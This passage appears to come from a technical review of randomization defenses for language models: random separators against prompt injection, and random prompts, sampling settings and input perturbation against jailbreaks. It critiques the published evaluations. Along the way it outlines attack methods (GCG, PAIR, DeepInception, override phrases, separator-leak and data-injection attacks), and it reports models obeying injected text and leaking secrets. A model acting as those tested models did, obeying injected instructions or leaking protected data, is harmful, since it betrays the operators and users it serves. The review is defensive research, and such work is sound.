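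They then proved that a mix of classifiers can beat any given classifier. To build the mix, the defender works out the best attack on the given classifier, finds a second classifier that does best against that attack, and uses the second one a small part of the time. The proof assumes an attacker who is subject to the penalty and doesn't randomize. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a mix of two networks kept 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for a single network trained on attacked images (adversarial training).

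Under a better attack, the gain disappeared and the mix was less robust than the single adversarially trained network. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found a flaw in the usual attack on such mixes, which follows the gradient of the average loss. For simple linear classifiers, this amounts to attacking a blended classifier that may not be in the pool, and it can miss a change to the input that would fool a real member. Their attack takes the members one at a time and keeps a change if the pool's average accuracy doesn't rise.

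A year later Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a mix of two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each one. Let R be the share on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but never both with the same change. A mix beats the better classifier if and only if

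R > |η₁ − η₂|.

An even draw is then optimal, and the attacker succeeds on (η₁ + η₂ − R) / 2 of the inputs. To apply this to prompts, suppose an attacker can succeed on 50% of tasks under one prompt and 40% under another. Randomizing helps only if R, the share of tasks on which the weaknesses are separate, is more than 10%. If R is 30%, the even draw lowers the attacker's success to 30%. If R is 5%, it gives 42.5%, which is worse than the 40% under the second prompt alone, so the company should keep that prompt. The attacker here is stronger than in the earlier tables, because they can choose a new attack for each input.

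This condition explains much of what went wrong with the 2020 mix. Pinot and colleagues trained their second network without protection, so an attacker could fool it on every image, and the difference |η₁ − η₂| was large.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also give limits for larger pools. A mix is never worse than its worst member. If the members, ordered from strongest to weakest, have failure rates η₁, η₂, η₃ and so on, no mix can have a failure rate below the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on. A mix of three prompts that each fail 90% of the time will therefore fail at least 30% of the time, even if no attack works on more than one of them. In a pool of two, adding a second prompt more than twice as vulnerable as the first can't lower the failure rate below that of the first alone.

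Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extended the condition to pools of any size. They showed that a mix's risk equals the average risk of its members minus the average "matching penny gap". For each input, this gap is the probability of drawing a member that the attacker could fool with some change, minus the highest probability of drawing a member that any single change would fool. A mix beats its best member if and only if the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. Weak members raise the average risk, so they must also widen the gap enough to offset that increase.

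For the CV screener, the average risk of a known prompt is 0.9 and the value of the uniform draw is 0.37, so the same subtraction gives a gap of 0.53. The universal attack reduces the gap to 0.3.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct two extreme cases. In the first, an attacker can fool any classifier in an infinite family, but no single change fools two of them, so each classifier alone has a risk of 1 and the mix has a risk of 0. A large random address comes close to this against an exploit that needs the exact value. In the second, any change that fools a stronger classifier also fools the weaker ones, so the mix's risk equals the average risk of its members. Prompts that only reword one another are probably closer to the second case.

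They also proved that randomness is unnecessary when there are only two possible answers. For any random mix, there is a fixed weighted vote of all its members that is at least as robust. The screener could run each CV under all three prompts and approve it only if at least two of them approve. If the prompts fail independently, an attack tuned to one of them would succeed 17% of the time, compared with 37% under the random draw. But the universal attack would succeed 65% of the time instead of 60%, and every CV would need three runs.

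This guarantee no longer holds when there are more than two possible answers. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut et al., 2025) gives examples where randomizing significantly lowers the best achievable risk, and identifies three structural conditions the data must meet for this to happen. An agent that chooses among many tool calls looks more like this case, although the theorems are about classifiers and don't transfer directly to prompts.

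Randomizing can also modestly improve the robustness of real networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five small networks one after another, each to resist attacks on the mix so far. Choosing among them at random kept 47.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of the attack that had defeated the 2020 mix, compared with 42.0% for a single adversarially trained network. A mix of five networks trained separately from different random starting points reached 45.8%. In both mixes, every network was reasonably robust, a condition the 2020 mix did not meet.

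### Three comparisons that a test needs

A test of randomized prompts should compare the random pool with the best single prompt in it. On a fixed list of attacks, the attacker's success rate against the pool is the weighted average of the rates against its prompts, so the pool can tie with its best prompt but never beat it. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) makes this point about pools of models. If a random pool beats a fixed prompt on such a list, either the pool contains a better prompt or the difference is noise. Randomization can produce a real gain only when the attacker has to choose an attack without knowing which prompt will be drawn.

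The evaluator also has to choose the best single prompt using different attacks from those used for the final score. Otherwise that prompt benefits from hindsight that no operator has. Bhatti and Vaddina measured this effect for the choice of model on HELM Safety, a benchmark of harmful requests. When they split the requests at random, the best model chosen on the test data had a harm rate 0.3 to 3 percentage points lower than a model chosen on earlier data. The gap was 4.5 to 11.3 points when the test requests came from categories missing from the earlier data, which is the situation of an operator who expects new kinds of attack.

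Evaluations should report the success rate of each attack against each configuration along with the averages, because the overall average doesn't show whether randomizing helps. If every attack in the screener example succeeded 37% of the time on every prompt, the overall average would be the same as in the original table, but randomizing would add nothing because a known fixed prompt would already limit the attacker to 37%. Each rate also needs enough trials, since with 20 trials the estimate of a true 50% rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

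The choice of attacks to include in the table matters as much as the success rates measured for them. The "best attack" in a test is only the best one found, so the true highest success rate may be higher. The 2020 mix looked strong because its test lacked attacks aimed at one member at a time. A table for prompts should include those as well as attacks optimized against the whole pool. Bhatti and Vaddina test two kinds of attacker separately, one who must use a single template for every model and one who knows which model will answer. For prompts, the difference between these two attackers' success rates would measure the benefit of keeping the draw secret. Nasr and colleagues say that human attackers often do better than automated ones against dynamic defenses, which is a reason to include people in the search for attacks.

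Finally, the evaluator should test against an attacker that adapts, and state how many tries it gets. In the screener example, attacks on the uniform draw succeed 37% of the time with one try, 75% with three and 99% with ten. The number of tries allowed in published tests varies just as widely. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), an attacker that didn't know the text of the defense used a language model to rewrite its attacks. Within 50 queries, it found one that always got past the strongest single prompt defense on GPT-4.1-mini. A similar attacker made no progress against Claude Sonnet 5 in 900 queries, although it used a different model for the rewriting.

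A short test can also miss failures that a longer one would find. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran an adaptive attacker for hundreds of rounds against nine defense configurations, and every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all the planted secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked them too but took longer, so a ten-round test would have overstated its safety.

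The evaluator should also state the redraw schedule, and attack the pool and the single prompt during the same period. The successful attack on GPT-4.1-mini no longer worked when the researchers retested it, and they could not determine whether the provider had changed the model.

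## Do random separators stop injected instructions?

A random separator should stop attackers from imitating the boundary around a CV to pass off their text as the company's instructions. A clear separator may also help the model recognize outside text, even if attackers know what the separator is. Most published tests of random separators measure the two effects together.

### From fixed marks to random ones

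*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) tested whether putting three single quotes on either side of the outside text protected GPT-4 from an attack that combined known tricks. Averaged over seven tasks, the attack scored 0.75 out of 1 without a defense and 0.48 with the quotes. On summarization, which most later tests of separators also use, the quotes lowered the attack's score only from 0.75 to 0.72. When there was no attack, they also reduced GPT-4's score on correcting grammar from 0.48 to zero.

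Microsoft researchers then tried more conspicuous marks. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, compared three methods:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the outside text.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the text with a special character, so that the mark runs through the whole document.
- Encoding converts the text into a format such as base64, which looks like random letters and digits but which a capable model can decode.

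In each case the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. The researchers wrote 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to summarize them, it followed the instruction about 60% of the time. A warning in the system prompt hardly changed this. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. However, GPT-3.5 made many more mistakes on ordinary tasks when it had to decode the text.

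These markers were all fixed, and the attack documents didn't try to imitate them, so unpredictability can't explain the improvement. The markers probably worked by making the outside text easier to recognize.

Hines and colleagues recommend random markers for a different reason: the system prompt may leak. If the software picks a new marker of k characters from a set of N before each request, an attacker has a 1/Nᵏ chance of guessing it. Five characters from a set of 30 give about 24 million possibilities. They also suggest placing the markers at random positions, because attack text without spaces would escape ordinary datamarking. They report no tests of either idea, and found that the choice of marking character made little difference.

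Encoding has its own weakness if the attacker can reverse it. ROT13, for example, shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. If an attacker shifts the malicious instruction first, the defense will turn it back into plain English. This is much like the deputy attacks on randomized software.

By July 2025, Microsoft (2025) described the marker in spotlighting's delimiting mode as randomized. It classes spotlighting as a probabilistic defense, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee protection, and combines it with an attack detector, access controls and requests for the user's consent. Microsoft compares the layer that limits damage after a successful injection, not spotlighting, to address-space randomization. It also offers spotlighting to customers as part of its Prompt Shields product.

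Not every test of "spotlighting" uses random markers. The version in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, puts the same pair of French quotation marks around every tool result, as *RAISED* (2026) describes. Scores for that version measure the effect of a fixed, public marker.

Other companies advise their customers to use random markers. Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching* tells developers to enclose untrusted data in a random sequence, generate it from a secure source, and use a new one for every prompt. *Best practices to avoid prompt injection attacks*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends "salted" tags, whose names include a random sequence that lasts for one session.

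AWS puts these tags around the operator's instructions and tells the model to follow only what is inside them. A leak is especially dangerous because anyone who learns the sequence can write text that the model has been told to obey. The sequence could easily leak, since a model that used the tags in its answers would print it too. AWS reports that the model stopped revealing the sequence once all the instructions were inside a single tag consisting only of the sequence.

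### Polymorphic prompt assembling

Wang and colleagues turned the idea of random separators into a complete defense, polymorphic prompt assembling. For each request, the software does the following.

1. It picks a pair of opening and closing separators at random from a list.
2. It puts the user's text between them.
3. It picks a system prompt at random from a list of templates.
4. It fills the chosen separators into the template, so that the prompt tells the model where the user's text lies.
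5. It joins the system prompt and the enclosed text and sends them to the model.

To find good separators, the researchers used a genetic algorithm. They began with 100 separators, from plain brackets to labeled rows of symbols, and tested each against variants of the 20 strongest attacks in their collection. They discarded any separator that let through more than 20% of the attacks and kept 20 as parents. A language model then wrote variations on the parents, and the cycle repeated. This yielded 84 separators that each let through at most 10% of the attacks, and no more than 5% on average.

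Length mattered more than the choice of symbol, and separators of ten or more characters consistently did better than shorter ones. Explicit labels such as "BEGIN" also helped. No emoji separator brought the attack success rate below 10%, perhaps because the model treated emoji as decoration. A fixed separator can also be long, explicitly labeled and free of emoji.

Wang and colleagues then calculate how well the defense should hold up against an attacker who knows the whole list but not the current draw. The attacker guesses one of the n separators and builds the attack around it. A right guess always succeeds, in their model, and a wrong guess succeeds at the separator's breach rate, the share of attacks that get through anyway. If m is the average breach rate, the attack succeeds with probability

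P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) m.

For 84 separators and a breach rate of 5%, this probability is 0.012 + 0.049, or about 6.1%. With a million separators it would still be 5.0%, so beyond the first few dozen, an operator gains more from better separators than from additional ones. An attacker who could make 20 independent tries at 6.1% each would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula also assumes that each attack text contains only one guess at the separator. Because the list is public, an attacker might put several closing separators into one document, much as attackers used filler code to make a software exploit work at many addresses.

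The assumption that a right guess always succeeds is more important. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with an attack that closes a pair of curly brackets, but they don't measure it for their 84 separators. Suppose a right guess succeeds with probability q. An attacker who knows a fixed separator then succeeds with probability q, while one who faces a random draw succeeds with probability q/n + ((n − 1)/n) m. Randomizing therefore lowers the attacker's success by

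((n − 1)/n) (q − m).

If attacks always succeed when the attacker knows the separator and succeed 5% of the time otherwise, choosing randomly from a pool of 84 separators lowers the attacker's success rate from 100% to 6.1%. But if knowing the separator doesn't help the attacker, randomizing achieves nothing, because a single published separator would also hold attacks to 5%. The value of random separators depends on the difference between these two success rates, and measuring it requires tests in which attackers sometimes know the separator.

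### Good separators or unpredictable ones?

Wang and colleagues tested the defense on an agent that summarizes text. They collected 1,200 attacks, at least 100 for each of 12 known methods, and sent each attack five times to each of four models. A Llama model judged whether the reply carried out the injected instruction. These are the overall success rates, with those for some of the methods:

| Attack method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
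|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 methods | 1.83% | 1.92% | 8.17% | 4.28% |
| Asking the model to play a role | 3.4% | 2.4% | 33.4% | 10.0% |
| Telling it to ignore earlier instructions | 2.2% | 4.4% | 25.2% | 5.8% |
| Pretending the task is complete | 4.8% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Escape characters | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.4% |

The two methods that worked best on Llama rely on persuasion and don't need to match a separator. Escape characters, which are meant to disrupt how the model reads the prompt's structure, almost never worked. This is roughly what we would expect if separators mainly stop imitation. But the researchers give no success rates for the same attacks on an undefended agent, so some of these methods may rarely work even without separators.

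The algorithm is supposed to pick the system prompt at random, but the main test used the same wording throughout. Wang and colleagues had chosen it by comparing five wordings on GPT-3.5, with the same list of separators and more than 300 attacks each. The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 21% with the best wording to 95% with the worst. The best wording specifies where the user's text is, instructs the model to ignore any instructions in it, and repeats the summarizing task in capitals. The worst calls the space between the separators a "valid input zone". Keeping the system prompt fixed therefore improved the result, since picking from all five with equal probability would have let through about 47% of the attacks, more than twice as many as the best wording alone.

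The separators varied in the main test, but the attacks didn't adapt to them, so the 1.83% on GPT-3.5 is only an average over separators. Apart from noise, at least one separator must have done as well or better on its own. The test therefore couldn't have detected any benefit from unpredictability. Wang and colleagues report no run with a single good separator, whether hidden from the attacker or revealed, and they leave adaptive attacks to future work.

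The size of the effect is hard to interpret. The best wording let through 21% of attacks on GPT-3.5 in the comparison of prompts but only 1.83% in the main test. Better separators, weaker attacks or both could explain the difference. The researchers had also refined the separators against variants of the strongest attacks in the main test's collection, so the final rates are probably somewhat lower than they would be on new attacks.

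Wang and colleagues also report 97.68% accuracy on PINT, a benchmark for detectors that classify inputs as attacks or harmless text, which puts their method second of 11. Dorzhiev and Liu don't consider such scores directly comparable with attack success rates, because a separator doesn't classify anything.

The released library combines random separators with other additions to the prompt. Its PyPI description, *Protecting LLM Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks with Polymorphic Prompt*, gives an example in which the same unlabeled row of symbols serves as both the opening and closing separator. After the user's text, the prompt includes an instruction not to reveal the model's instructions and then repeats the task. Repeating the task is a form of prompt sandwiching, which is itself a defense, so an operator who saw fewer successful attacks after installing the library would need further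 tests to tell whether the random separators were responsible.

### A new separator for every request

Dorzhiev and Liu extended the method to deal with leaks. To make each separator, their software combines the time, a session number and 16 random bytes, hashes them into a string that looks random, and keeps the first 24 hexadecimal digits. It places these digits between rows of equals signs, with the label "BEGIN" or "END". Knowing this procedure doesn't help an attacker who lacks the random bytes, but someone with access to the logs could reconstruct the separator.

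They compared this with drawing from the fixed pool, using 16 test texts. Most of the tests ran on Llama-3.3-70B, with one repeated on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These are the main results:

| Attack and model | Fixed pool | New separator each time | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised urgent command, Llama | 88% | 38% | 100 |
| The same command, DeepSeek | 45% | 38% | 100 |
| Order to disregard prior knowledge, Llama | 9% | 0% | 100 |
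| Instruction split into pieces, Llama | 87% | 13% | 30 |
| Several tricks combined, Llama | 40% | 20% | 30 |

The fall from 88% to 38% is too large to be chance, with 95% confidence intervals of 80–93% and 29–48%. On DeepSeek the intervals overlap, so the seven-point difference could easily be noise. Dorzhiev and Liu suggest that new separators help more on models that are more vulnerable to begin with, but comparing two models on one attack is weak evidence for that.

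The disguised command comes from *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether agents would install malware after reading a poisoned document. The injected text has digits in place of some letters and instructs the agent to run a command immediately, without asking for confirmation. Dorzhiev and Liu replaced the malware with a harmless phrase for the model to print.

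This attack doesn't rely on knowing the separator. The original message contains none, and Dorzhiev and Liu sent the same text in every run, so it couldn't have been adapted to the separator drawn for that run. No separator leaked in any run with this attack. The model also handles each request separately, so it can't distinguish a new separator from one drawn from a pool of 84. If the attack text is the same and contains no separator, only the separator's form can affect the result.

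The fall to 38% therefore probably reflects better separators. The new ones are 36 or 38 characters long and labeled at both ends, and Wang and colleagues had found that both length and labels help. The example in the released library has 20 characters and no labels, though some other separators in the pool do have labels. Wang and colleagues had also developed the pool on GPT-3.5, so its separators may work less well on Llama. Dorzhiev and Liu could have settled this by generating one separator with the new method, using it for all 100 runs, and checking whether the rate stayed near 38%, but they report no such control.

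The same doubt applies to the instruction split into pieces. Dorzhiev and Liu think unpredictable boundaries disrupted it, but this text was also fixed. It succeeded 87% of the time against the pool, while Wang and colleagues had reported 1.6% for attacks of this type on the same Llama model with the same kind of defense. The 1.6% is an average over at least 100 texts and the 87% comes from a single text, so the choice of text can matter far more than the separator. The smaller differences in the table are also uncertain, because with 30 runs the margin of error around a rate of 50% is about 17 points, not the nine that Dorzhiev and Liu state.

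The scoring method could also matter. For these attacks, a program counted an attack as successful if the reply contained the phrase that the attack told the model to print, so a model that merely mentioned the phrase while summarizing the text might count as compromised. Hines and colleagues treat such a reply as a failed attack, because the model noticed the instruction without obeying it. Dorzhiev and Liu found no false alarms in 100 ordinary replies, but the inputs for those replies contained no injected phrase, so the check couldn't reveal this problem.

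The evidence on leaks is stronger. When one text imitated boundary markers, the model revealed its separator in 47% of runs with the fixed pool and in none with new separators, although the attack itself failed every time in both conditions. Another text contained a request to repeat the separator, and the model did so every time in both conditions. New separators can therefore still leak, but a leaked one is useless for the next request. The fixed pool, by contrast, used one separator as many as eight times in 100 requests in the runs of the disguised command on Llama.

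An agent may read several documents while working on one request. If its software encloses them all in the same separator, instructions in one document could get the model to send the separator to the attacker, who could then use it in another document. To prevent this, the operator would need a new separator for each document, whereas AWS advises a new salt for each session.

Generating new separators adds 2.7 milliseconds per request, which is negligible next to the half second or more that a model usually needs to answer. Dorzhiev and Liu give the extra time as 2.7 microseconds, but their own measurements are 4.1 milliseconds with new separators and 1.4 milliseconds with the pool.

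### Attacks that have to match the marker

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing comparison, an attacker who knows the random string. It studies a related attack that disguises outside text as trusted data instead of as an instruction. An email might contain what looks like a second email from a colleague, or a product review might contain a fake button with the same number as a real one. The agent continues with the user's task but relies on the attacker's data.

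The researchers added six random characters to the field names in JSON, a common format for labeled data, and replaced the numbers of web page elements with random strings. They then tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, against attackers who made no guess, a wrong guess or a right one. The ranges are across models:

| Data format | No defense | No guess | Wrong guess | Right guess |
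|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 31–43% | 0–3% | 0–1.5% | 0–3% |
| Web page elements | 33–100% | 0% | 0% | 60–100% |

On web pages, the defense depended entirely on secrecy. In the earlier formula, m was zero and q was between 60% and 100%, so an unpredictable string gave almost the full benefit that Wang and colleagues assume. The fake button must carry the same identifier as the real one, so the attack depends on an exact value, the same kind of dependence that made random memory addresses effective.

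A leak could also leave the operator worse off than with no defense. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the attack succeeded 33% of the time with ordinary numbers and 73% of the time when the attacker knew the random string. The rate also rose for three of the other models, and it was already 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. AWS similarly warns that an attacker who learns the sequence in a salted tag may do better than one who imitates an ordinary tag.

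In JSON, secrecy made no difference. The attack failed even when the attacker had the right characters, so q was about as low as m. The JSON version of the defense also included an instruction to trust only fields with the correct ending, which the web version lacked. Either that instruction or the altered field names may have protected the models, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. Without the right-guess condition, the JSON results would have seemed to show that unpredictability stopped the attack.

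Choi and colleagues also found that attackers don't have to copy ordinary punctuation exactly. GPT-5.2 accepted forged JSON 36% to 43% of the time even when the quotation marks or brackets were wrong, whereas a conventional program would have treated it as plain text. A long random string seems harder to approximate, since wrong guesses almost never worked. But the method needs data with named fields or numbered elements, so it can't protect free text such as a CV.

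Operators can also prevent imitation without keeping the separator secret. *StruQ* (2024) describes a model trained to work with separators made of reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries that a user's text can't produce. A filter also removes imitations of ordinary text separators from the user's input. With a strong filter, the system was secure in the researchers' tests whichever of these separators they used. Operators who can't retrain their model can still filter. Hines and colleagues suggest using a Unicode character from a range reserved for private use, which shouldn't occur in normal text. The software can delete this character from the CV before using it as a marker, so the attacker can't insert it even after reading the whole system prompt.

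Filtering out everything that resembles a separator lowers accuracy more than randomizing field names does. When Choi and colleagues stripped quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted JSON fields, the models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%. With random field names, it was 74–84%.

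## Do random system prompts and sampling settings stop jailbreaks?

Separators do little against a jailbreak, because the attacker is the user and the harmful request is the agent's real input. The operator can instead vary the system prompt, the sampling settings, or the model that answers. Bocheng Chen and Qiben Yan of Michigan State University helped build two early systems of this kind, one in 2023 and one in 2024.

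### A random choice among eight chatbots

*Jailbreaker in Jail* (Chen, Paliwal and Yan, 2023) describes a system that handles each query as follows.

1. It sends the query to eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Google's Bard and several versions of Meta's Llama 2.
2. It scores each answer for quality, which is low for refusals and for answers that don't fit the question, and subtracts a penalty for toxicity.
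3. It discards every answer that scores below a threshold.
4. It picks one of the remaining answers at random.

The researchers report that this reduced the attack success rate from 37.5% to 0%. They tested four attack prompts, with these results for the chatbots on their own:

| Attack prompt | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Second | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Third | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
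| Fourth | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The 37.5% figure comes from the fourth prompt, where three of the eight answers were harmful. Over all four prompts, five of the 32 answers were harmful, so picking a chatbot at random with no filter would have produced a harmful answer about 16% of the time. The filter runs before the random choice. Once it has removed every harmful answer, any way of choosing among the rest, including always taking the highest-scoring answer, produces a harmful answer 0% of the time. The researchers did not report a run with the filter alone.

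They also count a fall in refusals to zero as an improvement, but three of the four prompts asked for a plan to destroy humanity, and refusing that seems appropriate. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of harmful content and defenses, cites the fall from 37.5% to 0% and credits it to randomized selection, without mentioning the filter.

### How sampling settings affect a refusal

The second system changes how the model picks its words. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token from them. Suppose the first word of the reply to a harmful request has a 60% chance of being "Sorry", a 30% chance of being "Sure" and a 10% chance of being "Well". The three usual sampling settings change these probabilities differently.

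- Temperature divides the scores before the model converts them, so the probability of token i is proportional to exp(sᵢ/T), where sᵢ is its score and T is the temperature. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of "Sure" from 30% to about 20%. Close to zero, the model always starts with "Sorry".
- Top-k keeps only the k likeliest tokens. With k = 1, only "Sorry" is left. With k = 2, the chance of "Sure" is 33%.
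- Top-p keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A value of 0.5 leaves only "Sorry", while 0.8 lets in "Sure" as well.

In this example, less randomness is safer. But a jailbreak is designed to make "Sure" the most likely word. If it succeeds, a temperature near zero makes a harmful reply almost certain, while a higher temperature leaves some chance of a refusal. The safest setting therefore depends on the model and the attack.

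Experiments on random sampling have had mixed results. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), models flipped between refusing and complying with a request at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. An attacker can exploit those flips by repeating the request until the model complies (the Nag Factor again), and the paper recommends temperature 0 where safety is critical. *DiffuGuard* (2025) tested four diffusion language models, which fill in a masked reply over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Choosing more randomly which words to mask again made these models safer but lowered the quality of their text.

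### FlexLLM's random settings and prompts

In *FlexLLM*, Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) reasoned that jailbreaks work by making reply openings such as "Here is" very likely, and that a wider choice of words would make those openings less likely. Their defense draws new sampling settings and a new system prompt for each request.

To build the pool of settings, they combined 19 temperatures, seven values of top-p, six of top-k and five limits on reply length, for a total of 3,990 combinations. They tested the combinations on AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, and gave each one a weight that determines how often the defense draws it. They also added settings close to the original ones. For the system prompts, they started from an eight-word instruction to be a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, asked ChatGPT to rephrase it, changing up to ten words, and kept the versions that did well on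 AdvBench.

The weights in the printed algorithm are puzzling. A setting that led to r refusals gets a weight of 1/(r + 1). A setting under which the model refused 99 harmful requests would therefore get a hundredth of the weight of one under which it refused none, so the defense would mostly use settings under which the model complies. The accompanying text also describes making settings that lead to refusals less likely, so this isn't just a slip in the formula. But the researchers elsewhere describe their aim as finding safe settings, and their experiments may have used a different rule from the one they printed.

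They tested the defense on five open models of about seven billion parameters each, using attack prompts made with four methods. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of odd-looking characters to append to a request. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request until it works, and DeepInception hides the request in a story within a story. For the first three methods, they took prompts for 50 harmful requests from earlier work, so these attacks were static.

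The defense reduced the average attack success rate across the four methods from 33% to 15% on Dolphin-Llama2-7B, an uncensored model. The other four models had little room for improvement because their average rates without the defense were already low, at 9% for Vicuna, 3% for Llama 2, and zero for Guanaco and Falcon.

### Selection or randomness?

Chen and colleagues also compared their pool with one fixed sampling setting and with settings drawn purely at random. On Dolphin, PAIR succeeded 64% of the time against the fixed setting, 66% against the random ones and 32% against the selected pool. With 50 requests, the two-point difference between fixed and random is a single request. The averages over all four attacks are similar:

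| Model | One fixed setting | Random settings | Selected pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 50.5% | 49.0% | 14.5% |
| Vicuna | 11.5% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Guanaco | 5.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Falcon | 10.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

Except on Falcon, the random and fixed settings were within 1.5 percentage points of each other. Results improved with the selected pool, so the improvement appears to come from selection rather than randomness. An operator could probably get most of it by finding the best setting and keeping it, since a random pool can't beat its best setting on a fixed list of attacks. The researchers don't report how the best setting did on its own.

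It is also unclear what the selection improved. The full defense includes the chosen system prompts, which may account for some of the gain. Some settings cut off replies after 50 tokens, which leaves little room for harmful detail. Both the selection and the attack prompts drew on AdvBench, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new requests.

Several other figures in the paper need care:

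- The claim in the introduction and conclusion that success fell from 74% to 0% refers to DeepInception on Dolphin. The 74% is the rate under another defense, retokenization, which splits words into smaller pieces. Without any defense the rate was 10%.
- The 33% average for undefended Dolphin assumes that the attacker can choose the sampling settings that work best. With ordinary settings, the average was 20%, so the defense's 15% is a much smaller improvement for an operator who controls the settings.
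- Two tables disagree about how well the defense worked on Dolphin. Both list success rates of 32%, 10%, 16% and 0% in that order, but they list the attacks in different orders. DeepInception therefore succeeded either 0% or 32% of the time, and the second figure would mean that the defense made this attack more successful.
- On Dolphin, both the fixed and the random settings in the comparison did worse than no defense at all, at about 50% against 33%. The paper doesn't explain why.

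Chen and colleagues also tried GCG and AutoDAN on Llama 2 as adaptive attacks and reported 0% success for both. In their main results, both attacks also had 0% success on Llama 2 with no defense, so this test couldn't have shown a benefit.

Randomizing the sampling settings is also becoming harder, since some recent models don't let operators change them. Operators of those models can still randomize the system prompts. FlexLLM gives timings for a version that varied only the prompts, but doesn't report how many attacks it stopped.

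### Changing the prompt after the attack is ready

A test by the security company Sophos comes closer to isolating the system prompt's effect. Vörös's *Locking it down* describes the research, presented at a 2025 conference, which started with 300 GCG jailbreaks that all worked on the original Llama-2-7B. Roughly 40–60% of them still worked after ordinary fine-tuning or a change of system prompt.

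This is evidence that a new prompt breaks many ready-made attacks of this kind, but the size of the drop is partly due to how the researchers chose the jailbreaks. They picked only ones that worked on the original configuration, so almost any change would have made some of them fail. The original prompt would presumably be just as resistant to jailbreaks developed on the new one. A 50% survival rate is also not much protection against an attacker with several jailbreaks. If each survived independently, an attacker with three would have an 88% chance that at least one still worked.

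Sophos achieved far more by fine-tuning the model's weights to alter the internal pattern associated with refusals. This method, called "salting", cut the success rate of the old jailbreaks to 2.75%. An operator who only rents access to a model usually can't do this.

Keeping the prompt secret may matter less than choosing a good one. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares attack suffixes found by an automated search with and without information about the target's persona. The two searches ended with the same suffix in 79.6% of cases. The persona the model used when answering affected how often jailbreaks succeeded, but telling the attacker about it made no difference. The search ran with its default settings, and a more thorough one might have made better use of the information.

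If this holds more widely, an operator should look for the persona that best resists jailbreaks. Randomly switching between that persona and weaker ones would mostly give attackers a chance to face a weaker one.

### Randomizing the request and taking a vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) randomly alters the user's text and leaves the system prompt alone. The researchers chose this approach because they had noticed that changing a small share of a GCG suffix's characters often cut its success rate by more than a factor of ten. Their defense works in three steps.

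1. It makes N copies of the user's prompt and changes a percentage q of the characters in each copy at random.
2. It runs the model on every copy and checks whether each reply is harmful.
3. It takes a majority vote and returns a random reply from the winning side.

The vote is what separates this from drawing one configuration at random. If an altered copy still works as a jailbreak with probability s, and the copies are independent, then the attack wins the vote with probability

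Σ C(N, i) sⁱ (1 − s)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summing over every i greater than N/2,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i copies out of N. For ten copies and s = 20%, this is only 0.6%. For s = 70%, it is 85%, so the vote makes the attack more likely to succeed than it would be against a single altered copy. Voting magnifies whatever advantage one side already has. It should therefore work well against brittle strings of characters and badly against a persuasive request that remains readable with a few typing errors.

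Without a defense, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. When the defense used more than six copies of the prompt, each with random character swaps, both rates fell below 1%. The success rate of PAIR, which writes ordinary sentences, only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4.

The defense runs the model N times for each request, and garbling the input makes the answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) tries to reduce this loss of accuracy by transforming the request in ways that preserve its meaning.

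### Prompts adapted to each request

Several defenses from 2026 also change the model's instructions from request to request, but they do so to suit the request. They don't depend on the attacker being unable to predict the instructions, so they aren't moving-target defenses.

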